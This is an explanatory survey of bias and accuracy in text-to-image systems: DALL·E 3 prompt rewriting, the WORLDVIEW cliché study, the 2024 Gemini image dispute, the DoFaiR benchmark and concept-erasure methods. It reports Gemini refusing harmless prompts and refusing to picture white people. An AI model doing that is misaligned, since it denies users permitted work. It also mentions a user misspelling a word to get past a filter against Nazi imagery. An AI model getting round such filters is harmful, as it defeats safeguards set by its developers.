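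The system card doesn't include *q*, but users posted what they said were ChatGPT's instructions in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* These copies are unconfirmed, and they differ. Both include an instruction to make choices "grounded in reality", so that people in a given occupation are not all of the same gender or race. One also includes an instruction to give all descents "EQUAL probability", with six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If a system followed that list literally, a third of the people would be white, because the list includes both "Caucasian" and "White", and nobody would be East Asian.

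Choosing each person's descent separately also makes unusual families the norm, even if the overall mix is right. Urman and colleagues recorded DALL·E 3 rewriting the prompt "a family" to describe an East Asian mother and a Caucasian father with a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle-Eastern toddler. Such a family could exist, through adoption for example. But if each person's descent were chosen independently from six equally likely options, all five members would have the same descent in only about one in 1,300 families.

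### Which prompts the rule catches

In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and found that small changes in wording affected whether it added diversity. For "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt included the phrase "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some range of skin tones. For "rich people", the rewritten prompts did not mention diversity, and the images generally showed little diversity.

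They also generated 20 images of "a successful person", and all 20 showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. The rewritten prompts had added tailored suits and city offices but hadn't mentioned sex, race or age, so those came from the image model. OpenAI said it would ground prompts like "a successful person", which describe a generic person and leave all three traits open.

Cordero and colleagues' images vary in a similar way. White people made up 27% of the doctors and 23% of the musicians, but 92% of the "unethical" people and 93% of the "corrupt" ones. All the corrupt people were men. Cordero and colleagues suspect that developers programmed the system to avoid the most harmful racial stereotypes. The rewriter may have described corrupt people as white, or it may have left their race unspecified, so that the image model's own default determined it. The study can't distinguish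 between these explanations because it examined only the images, not the rewritten prompts.

If the system adds a vague word like "diverse" instead of an attribute like "Black" or "female", it doesn't choose attributes from a mix *q*, and the people shown depend on how the image model interprets the word. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compares ordinary occupation prompts with versions worded to reduce stereotypes, and the results depend heavily on the model. With the reworded prompts, Grok-2's images of several occupations showed few or no White people, and its CEOs, software engineers and teachers often became all female. DALL·E 3's CEOs were closer to racial balance, at 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White, but all were women.

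### WORLDVIEW: rewriting and national clichés

The largest study of rewriting concerns countries more than race or sex. Urman and colleagues (2026) built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. They began with 280 short English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas including housing, politics, work and religion. They made 31 more versions of each description, each naming a country or territory and using a language spoken there. The Italian version, for example, asks in Italian for a living room in Italy.

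They submitted the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts as well as the pictures. Some examples show what the rewriting added:

| System | Prompt | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | An opposition politician in Australia | Sydney Opera House, a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| DALL·E 3 | A person doing sports in Egypt | The Nile, the pyramids |
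| GPT-Image | A lawyer in Finland | Snow-dusted buildings, a Finnish flag motif |
| GPT-Image | A party in Ukraine | Embroidered shirts, yellow and blue ribbons |

The first measure is the Contextual Markedness Score (CMS), which captures how far the rewritten prompt moves when the user names a place. A program called a sentence encoder turns each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, *e*, that represents its meaning. For prompt *p*, system *m* and context *c* (the place and language), the score is:

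CMS(*p*, *m*, *c*) = 1 − cos(*e*(*p*, *m*, no context), *e*(*p*, *m*, *c*))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical texts score 0. Each context's score is the average over the prompts.

The United States had the lowest score on all three systems, at 0.21–0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24–0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts scored nearly as high. The rankings were moderately similar across systems, with a Kendall's τ between 0.57 and 0.67 for each pair (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones).

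A high score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one with no location given. The difference in scores between countries is what matters for defaults.

The second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score (CFS), captures whether the rewriter uses the same few words for a country whatever the topic. Urman and colleagues took the words that rewriting had added, removed place names, and gave each word a score called TF-IDF. It is high for words that are common in one context's prompts and rare in the others'. They then calculated two fractions:

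Prevalence = (different added words with a TF-IDF above a threshold) / (all different added words)

Spread = (prompts with at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words) / (all prompts)

CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

The threshold is the score that 75% of the words on that system fall below. Other thresholds and numbers of words gave broadly similar rankings.

Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. Finland, with prompts in Swedish, reached 0.55 on GPT-Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages on every system. Only 15–22% of the added words in these contexts were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten distinctive words appeared in 77–96% of prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts about advertising, politics or family life. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest.

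The formula favours this pattern because it averages prevalence and spread, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. Urman and colleagues, however, write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. A hypothetical country with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.54, higher than one with 0.35 and 0.55, which scores 0.45. A geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, reverses the order (0.40 against 0.44). Switzerland's rank therefore depends partly on the choice of average, but the repetition of snow and chalets does not.

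Many of the distinctive words are clichés, such as pyramids and the sphinx for Egypt, sombreros and mariachi for Mexico, and desert and thobes (long robes) for Saudi Arabia. Urman and colleagues judged these by inspection and do not say what a fair picture of each country would contain.

The language of the prompts complicates the markedness scores, because the baseline is always in English while most of the prompts that name a place are in another language. Part of Finland's score, for example, may come from the use of Finnish rather than the mention of Finland. But language can't explain the whole ranking. Germany, with prompts in German, came third from the bottom, below Australia and India, for which the study also used English prompts. Part of every score may also be noise, because a rewriter can produce different texts from the same prompt.

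### Does the rewriting change the pictures?

When a rewritten prompt and its picture share a cliché, the image model might have produced it even without the rewriting. To test whether rewriting was the cause, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, and kept all other settings the same. They limited the test to English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, plus the baseline. A vision-language model then described every picture, and they calculated the scores from the descriptions.

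Rewriting increased markedness for all four countries on Flux and for all but India on SDXL. The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on Flux, but the rise was uneven:

| Country | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, rewritten | Flux, original prompt | Flux, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
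| United Kingdom | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |

Three of these eight pairs include a value above 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions. The scores are probably sums of prevalence and spread rather than averages, so they aren't comparable with the 0.55 for Finland. The United Kingdom accounts for half of the total rise on SDXL and 80% of it on Flux. Without it, the average rise would be 0.08 on SDXL and 0.04 on Flux.

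The changes in individual words are more convincing. With Flux, rewriting the prompts raised the share of descriptions of British pictures that contained "jack", as in Union Jack, from 11.7% to 39.8%. "Desert" rose from 0% to 14.3% of the Australian descriptions, and "suburban" from 1.8% to 12.9% of the American ones. On each model, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common and only one or two became less common. India was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

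Rewriting causes some of the clichés, but the image models add many themselves. On average, only 33–46% of the most distinctive visual terms in the three commercial systems' pictures were also among the most distinctive terms in the rewritten prompts.

The causal test leaves out most of the countries with the strongest flattening. Urman and colleagues partly addressed this with an extra test on Switzerland. It compared rewritten English prompts, English prompts that named Switzerland, and prompts in German, French or Italian. Changing only the language brought in terms with little cultural meaning, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting brought in "lederhosen" and "fondue", which supports the main result for one more country.

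The test also depends on which language model rewrites the prompt. GPT-Image lets programmers choose that model, and the researchers used a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money. ChatGPT may rewrite its users' prompts differently.

### Safety wording and quality wording

The koala behind the Australian politician serves no obvious safety purpose. OpenAI's documentation, as a user quotes it in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, said prompts were rewritten "for safety reasons, and to add more detail", because detail generally improves the image. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which documents the same step on its Azure cloud service, also gives both reasons. Customers there could not switch the step off for DALL·E 3, which Microsoft retired in March 2026. In Microsoft's example, rewriting a request for a watercolour of the Seattle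 skyline added a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Rewriting similarly added the pyramids behind an Egyptian runner.

Wording added to improve image quality can also change who appears. Imagen turned the prompt "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach. Park and colleagues studied this kind of effect in open models that use a language model to interpret prompts under standing instructions, called a system prompt. When they removed the default system prompt, the internal representations of prompts such as "a botanist" became less associated with either gender, and text decoded from those representations contained fewer gendered words. The decoded text matched the demographic attributes of the people in the pictures 64% of the time.

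Across eight models, those with a language model also produced more skewed images than those without one, measured against equal shares. This is weaker evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Park and colleagues then developed FairPro, a method that uses the language model to reduce the skew. The language model writes new instructions for each prompt, asking for variety only in what the user left open. The images became less skewed, and scores on a standard test of how well images match their prompts barely changed (0.874 against 0.877 for Qwen-Image).

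Prompt rewriting probably also affects how people are dressed. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for images of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the images, sometimes on people playing soccer. DALL·E 3's rewriting had added the word "traditional" to the prompts for 50.3% of its images with such dress and 16.6% of those without. The word was absent for about half of DALL·E 3's images with traditional dress, so the image model must often have produced such clothes by default or in response to other cues.

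A safety edit seems to stand out from the general decoration in one place in WORLDVIEW's data. For mainland China, DALL·E 3's ten most distinctive words include the ethnic group names Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan. None of these are in the top ten for either of the other systems. An instruction to specify every person's descent would produce this result, and OpenAI is known to have tuned DALL·E 3's rewriting in that direction.

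Isolating the effect of the diversity instructions more firmly would require running the same rewriter on the same prompts with and without them. OpenAI had both versions in 2023. It published the scores, a few sample pictures from before and after the tuning, and a chart of how often different groups appeared in the early trial. It did not publish a similar chart for the tuned version.

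## When added diversity contradicts the facts

A rule that adds a race and a sex when the user omits them can work for "a firefighter", but it can cause errors when the prompt describes people whose race is documented. Google's chatbot Gemini made this error on many prompts in February 2024, and the resulting public dispute led researchers to test how diversity instructions affect historical accuracy.

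### Gemini in February 2024

At the start of February, Google enabled Gemini to generate pictures of people, using an image model called Imagen 2. On 21 February, users began circulating some of the results. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes a request for "a 1943 German Solidier", which the user misspelled on purpose to get past a filter against Nazi images. The soldiers in the pictures appeared to be Black, Asian and Indigenous. Other users posted pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pauses Gemini's Image Generator After It Was Accused of Being Racist*, a Black medieval British king.

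Some complaints did not involve history. Quartz quotes a former Google employee who shared results for "an Australian woman" and "a German woman" and wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes several tests in which Gemini refused to show a white person, on the grounds that this "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". B&T's *Google's AI Image Generator Under Fire For "Historically Inaccurate" Images* reports users' claims that requests for Black people did not have this problem.

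Google first responded, in a statement reproduced on downes.ca, that showing a wide range of people is "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here". Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) reported that on 22 February the company stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

A day later, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and was refusing harmless prompts. Raghavan defended the original aim because Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range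 of people. But he said users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

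The pause lasted six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announced return to 28 August. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, image generation of people would return first for paying users, in English, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Gemini would not depict minors or produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. In the announcement, Google mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and "clear product principles", but did not explain what would now determine when Gemini varied the people it showed.

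### What Google did not explain

The word "tuned" does not specify the mechanism. Google could have trained the image model further, given the chatbot standing instructions, or added words to users' prompts, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. Many outsiders assumed that it added words. According to a University of Nicosia newsletter (2024), Gemini was "likely" secretly adding diversity terms to certain prompts. The pictures are consistent with all three mechanisms.

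Raghavan also did not say what mix of people Google was aiming for, how the company had tested historical prompts before the launch, or why the model had become more cautious. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, a news agency report, called his account a "partial explanation".

### Three readings of the episode

Critics such as Elon Musk saw an ideological choice. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that they called Google "woke" and that others accused it of bias against white people. Gemini's refusals to picture white people are the best evidence for this reading. A model that was merely too cautious about race should have refused to picture Black people too, so if users described the difference correctly, growing caution doesn't fully explain the refusals. Critics also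 cited Gemini's written answers, including one that it was "difficult to say" whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm.

However, the evidence on refusals comes from scattered tests and screenshots rather than a count of matched requests, and Raghavan denied that Google wanted to refuse pictures of any group. The pictures of German soldiers are weaker evidence of ideology, since showing Black Nazis serves no obvious political aim. Showing a range of people by default was a value choice, but Google openly acknowledged it.

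Producing racially diverse soldiers in Nazi uniforms required both a lack of historical knowledge and an edit that favored diversity. GZERO Media calls language models "stylistic mimics, not sources of truth" and argues that an image generator can reproduce a Nazi uniform but has no information about who wore it. This helps explain how the wrong faces could appear in the right uniforms, but not why those faces were diverse. A model that only imitated old photographs of German soldiers would probably have produced white men without any knowledge of history.

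Google's explanation is that it applied a reasonable aim too widely. This fits the soldiers, the popes and the Founding Fathers, as well as the many requests for which a range of people is unobjectionable, arguably including "an Australian woman". But it doesn't explain the refusals, which Google attributed to a separate cause. It also leaves open how well Google tested the model, because popes and Founding Fathers are obvious prompts to try before a launch. Pichai's promise of "robust evals" suggests that the earlier ones were inadequate.

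### The factuality tax

The Gemini pictures came from users who were often looking for failures, so they don't show how common the problem was. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it more systematically in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 because Gemini was still not generating images of people.

The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each entry names a historical event, a group of participants, the races or sexes present in that group, and which one was dominant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and labelled them using passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

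For each entry, Wan and colleagues asked for an image showing the faces of representative participants, then repeated the request with one of two diversity instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added the condition "if all individuals can be" such a participant regardless of skin colour or race. A classifier sorted every face into one of seven racial categories.

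A picture's accuracy score is the share of the seven categories it gets right, by including a group that was there or leaving out one that wasn't. If everyone at an event was White and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people, it gets five of the seven categories right, for a score of 71%, and has two surplus groups.

The table gives the results for race with DALL·E 3. The surplus is Wan and colleagues' measure of excess diversity multiplied by seven.

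| Prompt | Accuracy, "diverse groups" wording (%) | Surplus groups | Accuracy, "if all individuals can be" wording (%) | Surplus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9 | 1.3 | 64.9 | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 64.8 | 1.5 | 62.9 | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 66.1 | 1.5 | 60.9 | 1.8 |
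| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6 | 1.0 | 69.5 | 1.0 |

Each instruction lowered accuracy by about eight points. Retrieving facts first raised accuracy above its original level, even with the diversity instruction still in place. In this method, a language model reads Wikipedia passages about the participants and adds the facts it finds to the image prompt.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning was less reliable. In some cases the language model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, but still included a plan to add women. Step-by-step reasoning did recover most of the lost accuracy on race, so Wan and colleagues seem too harsh in calling it a failure.

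DALL·E 3's pictures weren't very accurate without the instruction either. Part of the surplus may come from the face classifier, which has to tell White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces apart. DALL·E 3 also normally rewrites prompts, so its baseline may already have included some added diversity. But Stable Diffusion 2, which doesn't rewrite prompts, had about the same baseline accuracy (63.7%). The instructions reduced its accuracy by only three to five points, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely.

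Added diversity did not always reduce accuracy. On race, the pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of cases and less accurate in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. In the rest of the more diverse cases, accuracy did not fall, which can happen when the real participants were more mixed than the model's default.

The benchmark favours the retrieval method somewhat, because the method searches Wikipedia the same way Wan and colleagues did when they created the correct answers. The results for sex are also less reliable than those for race. One row for DALL·E 3 matches a row for Stable Diffusion in all four figures, which looks like a copying error. The study's main results, an 11.03% fall in accuracy and a 181.66% rise in excess diversity, are averages that may include that row.

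### Newer models

By 2025, too little variety was a more common problem than too much. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, generated 100 pictures for each of 60 prompts with nine image models. Twenty prompts, such as "ceo", left sex and race open. They treated sex as fixed for another 20, such as "pope", and race as fixed for the last 20, such as "samurai".

The test measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, and recall is the share of the groups that belong that are actually shown. A model that produced both male and female popes would have a precision of 50% for sex. A model that produced only Western CEOs would have a recall of 25% for race, since the test uses four racial categories.

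Almost all the models had high precision, but many had low recall. Imagen 3, which Google used to bring back images of people in Gemini, was among those that showed too few groups. Gemini may have behaved differently, because a chatbot can add its own instructions. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It had the highest recall of the nine models, but it also put people in pictures where they didn't belong more often than the others.

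Friedrich and colleagues then tried several ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. Steering the pictures towards randomly chosen groups, whatever the prompt, raised recall but lowered precision. They got the best precision and recall of any method they compared by first having the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the sex and descent of, for example, a pope. They did this several times and wrote the majority answer into the prompt.

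That result weakens the view that the Gemini episode was a purely technical failure. In a small test, an openly available language model could identify prompts that should not produce varied depictions, so a system could have checked for them before adding variety. It is unknown whether Gemini ran such a check.

But a model that has the knowledge may still not use it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguished between social groups in half of the questions and treated them alike in the other half. The factual questions included which groups are over-represented in an occupation. In nearly every case, telling a model to be unbiased made it worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but changed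 its answer to neither sex when told to be unbiased. More capable models were better at distinguishing between groups only when they should, but no better at recognising differences that existed.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the models replace the hard question of whether groups differ with an easy rule that groups should be treated alike. If so, the models contain the relevant knowledge but apply the rule instead of using it. Models that interpret pictures can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark of how trustworthy such models are, a model judged one portrait of classical musicians "the most historically accurate" because it included a diverse range of races and genders.

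### Why one rule cannot serve three prompts

The prompts "a doctor", "a pope" and "the US Founding Fathers" don't specify race or sex, so a rule that checks only for missing words treats them the same. But a doctor can be of any race or sex, whereas every pope has been a man and the Founding Fathers were white men.

| Rule | "A doctor" | "A pope" | "The US Founding Fathers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variety unless the prompt states race and sex | A range of people | Some women | Women and people of colour |
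| Never add variety | Whatever skew the model learned | Probably men | Probably white men |
| Match the record | The workforce of some country and year | Men, mostly European | White men |
| Vary only what the facts leave open | A range of people | Men, perhaps of several races | White men |

A request for "a doctor" refers to nobody in particular, and doctors can be of any race or sex. The developer still has to choose a baseline, but no choice contradicts the request.

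Only baptised men can be pope, as Friedrich and colleagues note, but the office has no racial requirement. The two images of popes that users posted together in 2024, one of a woman and one of a Black man, were therefore not equally wrong, since a Black pope in a picture of an imaginary conclave breaks no rule. If the prompt gives a year, it refers to one identifiable man, whose sex and race are already fixed.

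The Founding Fathers are particular people with known faces, so there is no default to choose when depicting them. A picture with different people in it is a picture of somebody else. A user who wants one, for example for a play with a mixed cast, can ask for it.

The last rule in the table gives the most defensible results, but what it requires depends on the facts, which the system has to look up for each prompt. Adding an instruction doesn't replace this lookup. When Wang and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged models to recognise group differences, the models recognised more real differences but also treated groups differently where they shouldn't have.

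Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, give a mathematical version of the conflict. Suppose a question has *k* possible groups and one right answer, and a model gives the right answer with probability *a*. The answers are most evenly spread when the errors divide equally among the other groups. On a scale where 0 means that the model always names the same group and 1 means equal shares, the highest possible evenness is:

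−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With four groups, a model that is always right scores 0 for evenness, one that is right 70% of the time scores at most 0.68, and one that scores 1 is right only 25% of the time.

The limit applies to questions with a single right answer. A system can still depict the Founding Fathers with complete accuracy and show a completely even spread of doctors, provided it can tell the two kinds of request apart. Huang and colleagues' own prompts show how hard that can be. They treat a portrait of "a person representing the highest" crime rate as a factual request with one correct race, and a portrait of "someone who is most likely to engage in shoplifting" as one that calls for an even spread. Many people would say neither has a correct race, since a crime rate describes a population and a portrait shows one person.

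### Where the record leaves the answer open

Looking up the facts helps less when historians don't know them or when the prompt is too broad. B&T points out that there is no record of Black Vikings but that there was at least one Black samurai. A Black samurai is therefore historically possible but unrepresentative, and whether depicting one is a mistake depends on whether the user wants a typical samurai or any samurai. In their benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues treat the race of "samurai" as settled. They do the same for "desert nomad", although several continents have deserts.

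*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) encountered the problem on a larger scale, with 30,000 pictures generated by three downloadable models from prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Because the prompts name no country, white people should be a majority in the pictures if the user has Europe in mind but a minority if the whole world counts.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić concluded that they could not reliably establish a factual baseline for such broad prompts, so they used GPT-4o's estimates instead. They checked these estimates against historical statistics where those existed, for education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.64 points. The check covered sex and continent but not race.

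Compared with those estimates, the models generally showed too many White people, though less so for the 21st century. FLUX.1 also showed too many men, even in pictures of cooking, but too many women in pictures of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. These errors occurred without any added diversity instruction, so removing a safety edit doesn't by itself make a model's depictions of history accurate. An automatic check also flagged anachronisms, such as modern devices, in a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s. The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

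### Disputes since 2024

Users still complain about added diversity. *ChatGPT image bias*, a blog post by Popular AI (2026), describes a September 2025 complaint from an Adobe Firefly user who wanted historical and sociological illustrations and reported getting unwanted mixtures of people despite explicit instructions. This is one person's report, but it matches Friedrich and colleagues' finding that Firefly was the model most likely to add people who didn't belong. The reported fault is also worse than the one Google admitted for historical scenes, because this user had stated what the images should show, whereas Gemini's tuning did not account for what prompts implied.

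Google has since faced the opposite accusation. Critics said its image model Nano Banana Pro, released on 20 November 2025 (Willison, *Nano Banana Pro aka gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, 2025), produced "white saviour" imagery, charity scenes of a white helper among African children in need.

The 2024 pictures added diversity to historical groups whose makeup is known. The white saviour pictures repeat a stereotype, even though volunteers in Africa can be of any race and are often African. Better historical information would have prevented the first error but not necessarily the second, because a volunteer in an African village could be white. The second error is that the model shows white volunteers too often, which a single picture can't prove.

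It is also unclear whether Google's response to the 2024 dispute contributed. The company may have weakened the tuning that varied the people shown, or that tuning may never have covered charity scenes. The pictures would look the same in either case. Popular AI similarly warns that neither a bad ChatGPT image nor the chatbot's own explanation of it reveals the cause.

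## Erasing a concept by mapping it to a substitute

Prompt rewriting doesn't change the image model, so the model can still produce whatever the developer wants to suppress. Concept erasure changes the trained model so it no longer produces a named concept, such as nudity, a company's logo or a living artist's style. This is much cheaper than filtering the data and retraining. People can still type the erased word, and the edited model must still produce an image, so most methods make the model treat the erased concept as another, called the anchor concept. For "nudity", researchers have used an empty prompt, "a person wearing clothes" and "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves".

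### Three editing methods

Let ε(*x*, *c*) be the noise that the original model predicts in a noisy picture *x* when the prompt is *c*, and let ε′ be the same prediction from the edited model. Many erasure methods share an objective that Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write in roughly this form:

minimise ‖ε′(*x*, erased) − ε(*x*, anchor)‖² + ‖ε′(*x*, neutral) − ε(*x*, neutral)‖²

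The first term makes the edited model respond to the erased concept as the original model responded to the anchor. The second term keeps the edited model's response to a neutral concept unchanged.

Concept Ablation, a method from 2023, names its anchor openly. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, the developer chooses "cat" and trains the model to make

‖ε′(*x*, "grumpy cat") − ε(*x*, "cat")‖²

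as small as possible. Another version trains the model on pictures of ordinary cats with the caption "grumpy cat". Either way, the substitute is whatever the original model draws for "cat", including its usual breed, colour and surroundings.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), also from 2023, doesn't need a named anchor. It compares the original model's prediction for the concept with its prediction for an empty prompt, ∅, and trains the edited model to go the opposite way:

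ε′(*x*, *c*) → ε(*x*, ∅) − η[ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*, ∅)]

The number η sets how far ESD pushes the prediction away from the concept. Suppose that for one pixel the original model predicts 5 with the prompt and 3 without it. If η is 1, the edited model learns to predict 3 − (5 − 3) = 1. *EMMA*, a benchmark of erasure methods, summarises ESD as mapping the concept to a blank (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), but a blank would give 3. ESD goes further than that, and no one specifies what kind of picture should result.

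*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues) presents UCE, a method that requires no training. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. Matrices in the image network then convert these into "keys", which determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and "values", which determine what the word contributes there. UCE rewrites these matrices directly.

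Let *W* be one of the original matrices and *W*′ the edited one. If *c* is the embedding of an erased concept, *a* that of its anchor and *k* that of a concept to keep, UCE minimises

Σ‖*W*′*c* − *Wa*‖² + Σ‖*W*′*k* − *Wk*‖²

where the first sum covers the erased concepts and the second covers the kept ones. Setting the derivative with respect to *W*′ to zero gives

*W*′(Σ*cc*ᵀ + Σ*kk*ᵀ) = Σ*Wac*ᵀ + Σ*Wkk*ᵀ

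and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

*W*′ = (Σ*Wac*ᵀ + Σ*Wkk*ᵀ)(Σ*cc*ᵀ + Σ*kk*ᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. The anchor appears in only one term, *Wac*ᵀ, so a developer can change the substitute by changing one phrase. Gandikota and colleagues also use the formula to reduce bias in how the model depicts professions, replacing *Wa* with a different target.

### The same edit with three anchors

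Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for how strongly the prompt implies a person and the second for how much clothing it implies. "Nudity" is (1, 0), "a person in a winter coat" is (1, 4) and "a swimmer" is (1, 1). The developer erases "nudity", preserves "a person in a winter coat", and doesn't think about swimmers. For simplicity, let the original matrix *W* leave every embedding unchanged.

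The second bracket of the solution doesn't depend on the anchor. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between rows, it is

[1 0; 0 0] + [1 4; 4 16] = [2 4; 4 16]

and its inverse is [1 −0.25; −0.25 0.125]. If the anchor is "a clothed person", at (1, 2), the first bracket is

[1 0; 2 0] + [1 4; 4 16] = [2 4; 6 16]

and the product is *W*′ = [1 0; 2 0.5]. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation with a different anchor.

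| Anchor | *W*′ | "Nudity" becomes | "A swimmer" becomes | "A person in a winter coat" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt (0, 0) | [0 0.25; 0 1] | (0, 0) | (0.25, 1) | (1, 4) |
| A clothed person (1, 2) | [1 0; 2 0.5] | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) | (1, 4) |
| A gardener in overalls (1, 3) | [1 0; 3 0.25] | (1, 3) | (1, 3.25) | (1, 4) |

All three edits remove nudity and protect the coat, but they affect the swimmer differently. With the empty prompt, the swimsuit stays but most of the person disappears. With the clothed person, the swimmer wears more than the anchor does, and with the gardener, the swimmer wears even more.

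Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so an edit can more easily separate nudity from swimming, and the developer can add swimmers to the list of concepts to keep. But one matrix can hold only so many edits. Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles while protecting the other artists on a list of 1,000. Image quality held up with 100 artists erased. With 500 erased, the FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, rose to 72.4, from 14.5 in the original model.

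### What should replace "nudity"?

Gandikota and colleagues replace an artist's name with "art" but replace "nudity" with an empty prompt. Wei and colleagues list the substitutes they used for each method, following the methods' original settings. MACE, in the last row, erases many concepts at once.

| Method | "Cat" | "Leonardo DiCaprio" | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Blank | Blank | Blank |
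| UCE | "Animal" | "Celebrity" | Blank |
| MACE | "Sky" | "Person" | "A person in a neutral and safe situation" |

Even with an empty prompt, which seems like the most neutral choice because it describes no one, a model draws images that reflect its training data. Using an empty prompt as the anchor assumes that these defaults are acceptable. When the erased concept is nudity, it also leaves unspecified whether a person should remain in the image.

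The substitute "a person wearing clothes" fits only when the request was for a person and dressing that person solves the problem. It suits a request for a nude photograph, but not one for a classical statue or an anatomical drawing, which have no clothed equivalent. The phrase also doesn't specify the clothes or the person's age, sex or race, so the model's defaults for "a person" determine them.

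When a substitute phrase names particular clothes, its writer determines more of what the picture shows. "A gardener in overalls and long sleeves" specifies an occupation, probably an outdoor setting, and more clothing than most people would require in a beach photo.

The more specific anchors do remove more nudity. In *Beyond Fixed Anchors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same editor, SPEED, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different anchors, then ran prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found. The gardener row also uses a second anchor, a gardener planting flowers in a public park, to replace "sexual".

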